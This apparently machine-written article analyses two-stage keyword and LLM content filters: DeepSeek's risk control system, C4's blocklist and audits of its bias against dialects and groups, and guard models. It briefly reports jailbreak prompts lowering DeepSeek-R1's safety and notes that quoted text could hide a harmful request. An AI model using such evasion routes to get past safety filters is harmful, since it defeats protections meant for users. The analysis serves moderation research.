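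V3 reviews only conversations that match the keyword list, so the keywords must have matched at least 66% of the questions that R1 answered unsafely. If they matched only 66%, V3 caught every unsafe answer it reviewed, and DeepSeek needs a longer list. If they matched all of them, V3 missed about a third of the unsafe answers, and its prompt needs revision. DeepSeek could measure how much each stage missed by having V3 review all 1,120 answers, including those without a keyword match.

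Withdrawing an unsafe reply also doesn't give the user a safe one. With the system, R1 gave safe answers to 64% of the questions, down from 69% without it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher unsafe rate (10.7%) than R1 with the system, but it rejected only 3.6% of the questions and answered 86% safely. DeepSeek prefers a safe answer to a rejection because the answer can warn the user about the risk. Without the system, jailbreak instructions made R1 far less safe. The system prevented most of the resulting unsafe answers by rejecting nearly nine in ten of the jailbreak prompts.

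### Ordinary conversations

All the test questions concerned sensitive subjects, and DeepSeek has not published the blocklist, so the results can't be used to calculate the escalation rate or the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. On the test, the system blocked about 7% of R1's safe answers. That rate is probably much lower for users who want help with homework or a spreadsheet, because their messages would contain few listed terms.

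The share of safe replies that the system withdraws greatly affects how many of its withdrawals are correct. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, and 1% would end in an unsafe reply. At 66% recall, the system would withdraw about 6,600 unsafe replies. If it also withdrew 7% of the safe replies, it would make about 70,000 mistakes, and fewer than one in ten withdrawals would be correct. At 0.1%, it would make about 1,000 mistakes, and 87% of withdrawals would be correct. The published figures are compatible with both cases.

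China now has a national standard that tests for part of this problem, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which DeepSeek helped draft. It took effect in November 2025, after DeepSeek's tests. Besides questions that a chatbot must refuse, the standard requires a bank of at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health. The service may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of these. Such questions would expose a filter that reacts to sensitive words alone, but they would not measure its error rate on everyday requests.

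### Languages and wordings missing from the list

DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages, using only a sample of the questions for the less common languages, which gave 9,330 questions. It awarded five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. With the risk control system, R1's score rose from 74.2% to 85.9% of the maximum and V3's from 75.3% to 86.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3%.

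This scoring rule favours withdrawing answers. A chatbot that rejected every question would score 80%, more than R1 did without the system. Withdrawing an unsafe answer gains four points and withdrawing a safe one loses only one, so random withdrawals raise the score if more than a fifth of the answers are unsafe, as R1's were in the Chinese and English test. The score of 85.9% does show that the system was selective, since rejecting every question would have scored less.

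A blocklist in Chinese and English would match almost nothing in an Amharic question, so V3 would never review the reply, however well it understood Amharic. DeepSeek's results suggest that the system somehow avoids this problem. With the system, R1's score rose in all 50 languages, by between 6 points in Khmer and 18 in Bengali, and by almost 14 in Amharic. Withdrawing an answer can add at most four of a question's five points, so the system must have blocked at least 17% of R1's Amharic answers, assuming the answers were otherwise the same. The blocklist may contain terms in many languages, the system may translate messages first, or the researchers may have skipped the keyword stage in this test, but DeepSeek does not explain which.

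Translated questions are also a poor test of unusual wording because they probably use standard vocabulary, whereas real users write slang, euphemisms and misspellings, or mix two languages in a sentence. A fixed keyword list becomes less complete as slang changes, so the Chinese standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. An earlier version, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, already had a section on keyword libraries.

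Some of the extra false matches from a longer keyword list are easy to prevent. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) describes a keyword and LLM pipeline for studying manipulative rhetoric in influencers' posts. The pipeline deletes quoted text before searching for keywords, so that a post does not match merely because it quotes someone. A chatbot could do the same when a user pastes in a news article to summarise, but a user could then hide a harmful request in quotation marks.

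### Filtering while the user waits

A developer filtering a dataset can take days and rerun the filter if the results are poor. In a live service, checking a reply before the user sees it delays the reply. DeepSeek's system avoids much of this delay by checking after each round, but a user may be able to read or copy a harmful reply before it disappears. DeepSeek does not report how long the review takes.

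The food delivery company DoorDash checks chat messages before delivering them. *SafeChat*, a talk by DoorDash engineer Pereira, describes the filter for chat between customers and couriers, who exchange more than four million messages a day. The first stage is a small classifier instead of a blocklist, and it usually takes less than a tenth of a second. It escalates fewer than 10% of messages to an LLM, which takes 2 to 10 seconds. Most users therefore notice no delay, but a few messages arrive late or not at all.

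DoorDash's LLM separately scores traits such as threats, profanity and sexual content, so the company can match its response to the severity of the message. It masks a swear word, blocks an insult, and lets someone who receives a threat cancel the order without paying. Pereira reports that safety incidents caused by verbal abuse fell by about half after DoorDash introduced the filter. This comparison has no control group, but it measures harm to users directly, unlike DeepSeek's test.

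A chatbot's filter can also use the model's reply as evidence. If a user asks how a nerve agent kills and the chatbot explains the symptoms and first aid, V3 can classify the conversation as safe even though the question contains an alarming word. A filter given only the question would have to infer the user's intent from its wording.

DeepSeek's keyword stage doesn't use this evidence, because it searches only the user's message. A harmless-looking question that draws a harmful reply will not reach V3, and neither will a follow-up such as "go on", unless the system carries over a match from an earlier round. Searching the replies for keywords as well would take almost no compute, though it would send V3 more conversations. The Chinese standard already requires a safety review of generated text, using techniques such as keyword libraries, when a model runs on a user's own device.

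Users can also complain when a live filter makes a mistake, whereas nobody notices when a web page is wrongly removed from a training set. Someone handling an appeal could start with V3's analysis and its list of broken standards. The Chinese standard requires a channel for complaints and a time limit for dealing with them. *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, the company's public guide to how its models work, gives an email address for requests about users' rights, but mentions neither the risk control system nor a way to appeal against a withdrawn reply. Even a good appeals process would reveal mainly false alarms, since few users report a harmful answer they asked for.

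### Logs from a filtered service

A service like DeepSeek's has LLM verdicts only on conversations that matched a keyword. If a researcher used the withdrawn replies as harmful examples and all other replies as harmless ones, the harmless group would include every harmful reply that the keywords missed. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* acknowledges a similar limit on its own results. Its rules filtered out 86% of posts before they reached the LLM, so its published rates depend on which posts the rules selected.

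Another problem with chat logs is that users react to the filter. If a reply disappears, the user may reword the question until it gets through. The log then contains several versions of one request, and the one that gets through may be unflagged because it avoids the listed words. Other users may give up or move to another chatbot. The unflagged harmful requests in the log will therefore tend to be the ones that keywords are worst at finding, and their number will depend on how persistent users are.

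The operator can correct for some of this by sending V3 a small random sample of the conversations that matched no keyword. If V3 found no violations in 3,000 of them, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate of violations V3 can recognise in those conversations. Before building its filter, DoorDash similarly ran an existing moderation service on its chat messages to learn how many were unsafe. A low single-digit percentage were, so the engineers concluded that a first stage could safely clear most of the traffic.

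## Who is filtered out: the C4 word list and later audits

DeepSeek has not published its blocklist, so outsiders can't check whose conversations it flags. For C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, both the blocklist and the pages it removed are public. Researchers at Google built C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and dropped every page that contained any word from a list of obscene terms, without using a classifier.

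The list includes "sex", "porn" and slurs for gay men and Black people. Its original purpose was to stop a search engine from suggesting these words while people typed. Withholding a suggestion does little harm to a search engine, but C4 discarded the whole page if it contained a listed word. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports about 395 million pages without the list and 365 million with it, so the list removed roughly 7.6% of pages.

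### The audit of C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The clusters show only a page's general subject, so some of the remaining 69% may have been hateful or obscene, though pages about medicine and legislation are unlikely to contain much hateful or obscene text.

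The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each went with removal:

association = log (removal rate of pages with the mention / removal rate of all pages)

A score of zero means the mention makes no difference. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages did contain the kind of material the list targets, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough figure.

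To study dialect, Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most likely variety of English, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. For training, those researchers estimated the senders' ethnicity from their locations and US census data.

| Most likely variety | Pages removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
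| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The classifier is less reliable on web pages than on tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to judge 1,054 texts that it had assigned to their dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those it gave more than 90%. Many of the texts in which they found no such features were lists of search terms or the names of rappers such as Lil Wayne.

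The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages whose vocabulary resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods, and the rate for African American English itself could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues also looked for grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he running", which a list of names would not contain. Every feature they measured was rarer after filtering, so the word list probably does remove the dialect at a high rate.

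### Counting the people in removed sentences

Stranisci and Hardmeier extended the question of who is filtered out from one word list to seven filters. They had surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to handling harmful pretraining text, from word lists to using only trusted sources. They also found that recent reports disclose less than earlier ones. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no such approach.

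For the comparison, they took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl. They searched the pages for names of people and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. The researchers use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

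| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's obscenity list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
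| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The obscenity list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, but women's share of all mentions barely changed, from 21.5% before the filter to 21.2% after it. C4 itself probably lost more mentions, because it dropped whole pages, while Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the list to single sentences.

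Replacing the list with a classifier would not have made the filtering more equal. FastText removed Western women three times as often as Western men, and profanity-check removed them four times as often. Perspective treated the groups almost equally, but it flagged only 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, and a filter that removes so little will show only small differences between groups even if it is biased.

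The last two filters, which select for quality, reverse the pattern and remove mentions of men more often. The Reddit-based filter would raise women's share of mentions to 24.7%. However, it does not work as a harm filter, because it kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

None of these figures measures how many of the removed sentences were harmful. A group's removal rate depends on both the share of sentences about it that are harmful and the filter's errors. Suppose 1.5% of sentences about Western men and 3.6% of those about Western women were harmful. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate for both groups would then remove 2.3% and 4.2%, the same rates as the obscenity list. Pornography may explain part of the gap. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation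 among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, although it was not among the five most common before filtering.

The most frequent matches suggest that there were also many mistakes. Hatebase's top five included "married to", and the obscenity list's top five included "dick". Some of the matches for "dick" may have been men called Dick, since the researchers looked only at sentences that name people.

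### How often guard models confirm the first stage

A second stage could correct such mistakes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran both word lists, the FastText classifier and HateBERT on another Common Crawl sample. They separated the 72,659 sentences that at least one of these four filters flagged from the 257,210 in the same documents that none flagged. They then gave both sets to three guard models of about 8 billion parameters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from academic research.

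The researchers present their results as rates of over-flagging, but they calculated each group's rate only on flagged sentences. The rates therefore show how often a guard model would confirm flags from a first stage made up of the four filters. At a rate of 19.4%, the model would overturn the other 80.6% of flags. The second column shows how many of the flagged sentences had matched the obscenity list.

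| Group mentioned | Matched obscenity list | Llama Guard confirmed | MD-Judge confirmed | Qwen3Guard confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

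The guard models overturned 58% to 81% of the flags on sentences about men, but 44% to 70% of those on sentences about women and 32% to 62% of those on sentences about transgender people. Qwen3Guard's rate of unsafe labels is high partly because the researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe.

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the systems erase marginalised groups. Judging by the second column, part of the difference may have a less damning explanation. Sentences about women matched the obscenity list more often, and the guard models agreed with that list much more than with the other three filters. Sentences about women matched the list 1.3 times as often as sentences about men, and Qwen3Guard also confirmed matches 1.3 times as often for women. For transgender people compared with cisgender people, both ratios were about 1.6. Qwen3Guard's gaps could therefore have arisen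 even if it responded to sexual content in the same way whoever the sentence was about. This explanation does not fully account for Llama Guard's gaps, which were wider than the list's, at about 1.6 and 1.8.

The rate for Central Americans is so close to 100% that it may come from a few websites repeating similar adverts. Checking this would require reading the sentences.

Among the sentences the first stage did not flag, each guard model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. About 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the four filters targets. MD-Judge, however, classified 2,948 sentences as containing toxic or demeaning content, which three of the filters do target. These verdicts are not human labels, but a developer can use them to decide which sentences to read first when checking what the filters missed.

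Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept explained how doctors examine warts. FastText flagged it, but Llama Guard and MD-Judge did not.

These percentages are not false positive rates for the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also kept some sentences that other people would remove, including an advert for escorts. They agreed with each other on 85% of decisions, but their chance-corrected agreement was a moderate 0.46.

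### Where the bias comes from

The first source of bias is the choice of words. In the 2026 audit, the obscenity list matched a larger share of the flagged sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender people, while Hatebase matched a smaller share (3.5% against 5.7%). Stranisci and colleagues attribute the lower Hatebase share to the list's lack of slurs aimed at transgender people. But part of the reversal is a product of how the set was selected. Every sentence had triggered at least one filter, so a group with more matches on one list will tend to have fewer on another. This kind of bias is the easiest to correct, because a developer can read the list, count each word's harmless matches and delete the words with the most.

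A classifier can also learn bias from its annotators' labels. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate speech datasets linked African American English with toxicity, and that models trained on them learned the link. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate as high as 46% on African American English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* reports the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

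Sap's group also told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those annotators were less likely to call it offensive. Part of the bias therefore came from people misreading the tweets. However, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such hints can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave African American English worse ratings, but the annotators' race made no difference, so recruiting by race is not enough either.

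A third source, which perfect labels would not remove, is the associations a model picks up from its training text. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive examples, a model may treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. LLMs pick up such associations in pretraining. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was positive about African Americans when the prompt named their race, but negative about people when only their dialect hinted at it. A test that only swaps group names would miss this prejudice.

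### Bias in current LLM moderators

Recent models make few of the crudest mistakes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four LLMs in September 2026 on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, filling each with the names of seven groups in turn. They calculated each group's excess error, which is its error rate minus the average for the other six groups on the same templates. If a model misses 10% of hateful statements about women and an average of 2% of the same statements about the other groups, the excess for women is 8 percentage points.

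The differences between groups on harmless statements mostly disappeared once the wording was the same. The full test suite had seemed to show more false alarms for some groups because it includes reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, for only some groups.

Two models missed more of the hateful statements about women, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4, though all four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements) above 95%. Their explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 classified "people like you" insults as attacks on a group when they named transgender people, but as dislike of one person when the same words were about women. The gap remained after Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. A model's stated reason may not be its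 real one, but the errors do not depend on the explanation.

Reclaimed slurs are still a problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general LLMs and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. No system agreed reliably with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Most of the models were old, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, so newer ones may do better. But Wang and Song's result for women suggests that a clearer definition will not always be enough for newer models either.

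### What a second stage can and cannot correct

Using a classifier to review the texts a blocklist flags can only reduce the number of harmless texts removed, for every group. The classifier can restore a medical page that contains "sex" or an article about same-sex marriage. C4 had no classifier, and the harmless pages it lost are a strong reason to use one.

The relative gap between groups can grow even as the absolute gap shrinks. As a rough illustration, applying Llama Guard's confirmation rates to the sentences that the obscenity list removed in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples would reduce removals from 4.2% to about 1.3% for Western women and from 2.3% to about 0.4% for Western men. The difference would shrink from 1.9 percentage points to 0.8, but mentions of women would go from about twice as likely to be removed as mentions of men to almost three times as likely. These rates include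 correct removals and come from different samples, so the true effect could be smaller.

A second-stage classifier can restore fewer posts if it shares the blocklist's biases. For example, a post containing a reclaimed slur stays filtered out if the slur is on the blocklist and the classifier also labels it as abuse. The 2026 audit measured agreement between the obscenity list and each guard model with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 for Llama Guard. Agreement is not a fault when both are right, but a developer who wants a second opinion on the list has some reason to prefer Llama Guard, which agrees with it least.

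A classifier that checks only the texts a keyword list flags cannot correct the list's misses. Sabadin and colleagues tested a multilingual keyword list and Qwen3Guard on implicit hate and on harmless sentences that resemble hate. In English, the list missed 61% of the implicit hate and wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless sentences, while the guard model missed 9% and wrongly flagged 26%. Used this way, the two would wrongly flag at most 26% of the harmless sentences but miss at least 61% of the implicit hate. In Arabic, the list missed all the implicit hate, so the guard model would receive none of it.

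Such a filter can remove harmless text by the same people it fails to protect. A list full of slurs will flag a community's in-group speech while missing politely worded hostility towards that community. Sabadin and colleagues argue from this that systems should identify harmful behaviour instead of harmful words. They work for or advise a company that develops such systems, and they did not test one.

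### The case for filtering and its costs

Abuse in the training data also harms the groups it targets, because a model can learn to repeat it. Microsoft's researchers measured a drop in sexual content, which suggests that C4's list did reduce unwanted material. In Deas and colleagues' study, native speakers also judged fewer of the African American English texts inappropriate or stereotyped after filtering than before. But they still judged 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% stereotyped. The speakers hardly agreed with one another on either question, so these percentages are only weak evidence that the list left plenty of demeaning text behind.

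Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web data. They argue that models trained on the filtered data will work badly on text by and about minorities in tasks such as translation and search. This is plausible, but the four audits of pretraining filters described here measure what text is removed, and none compared models trained with and without it. The objection is also much stronger against a list used to delete pages than against one used only to select pages for a classifier to check.

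Newer filters based on models may also remove dialect disproportionately. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. However, they selected the texts with the tweet-trained classifier at a probability of at least 0.8, and the dialect speakers in their study had found the dialect in fewer than a third of C4 texts in that range. Some of the filters may therefore have been reacting to song lyrics and lists of names rather than to dialect.

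Removing toxic text can also harm the people it describes by making models worse at detecting abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite research in which models trained without such text became worse at recognising toxicity. If a developer later uses one of these models as an LLM classifier, it might miss more abuse. Developers could limit both problems by keeping pages that discuss a harm and removing those that promote it, a distinction that Microsoft's topical and toxic labels make.

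When a social media filter wrongly removes a post, it directly silences the person who wrote it. If the filter misclassifies African American English, it silences members of a group that racist abuse often targets. Making the filter less strict would leave more of that abuse online. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, in every language it studied, full automation at any setting would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech.

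### Checking error rates by group

Removal rates are an easy first check because people can calculate them without labels. To find out whether a difference between groups is unfair, people have to label a sample from each group and calculate both the group's false positive rate and its miss rate, the share of harmful texts aimed at the group that the filter keeps.

Publishing only the false positive rate can be badly misleading. Sabadin and colleagues' keyword list flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, its best result in eleven languages. But the list's Hindi words were in Devanagari and the test sentences were in Latin script, so it could not match anything and also missed all the implicit hate.

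In a two-stage filter, the developer should calculate these rates after each stage. If the keyword stage wrongly flags one dialect far more often than another, the blocklist needs revision. If the gap appears only after the LLM classifier, the prompt or the model is the cause. As with overall recall, the sample has to include texts that the keyword stage cleared.

Wang and Song swap names in fixed sentences, so the rest of the content stays the same and any gap in the results comes from the name. This method suits groups that a sentence can mention, but it is little help in testing how a filter handles dialect, slang or reclaimed words. Those tests need texts by real speakers, labeled by people who know how the community uses such language.

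Small samples can produce gaps between groups by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. The best and worst groups still differed by an average of 9.2 points with 100 cases per group, and 4.6 points with 400. A developer needs about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate 10 points above the rest, and about 800 for a difference of 5 points. False positive and false negative rates need separate cases, so checking both for a 5-point gap across ten groups would take about 16,000 labelled texts.
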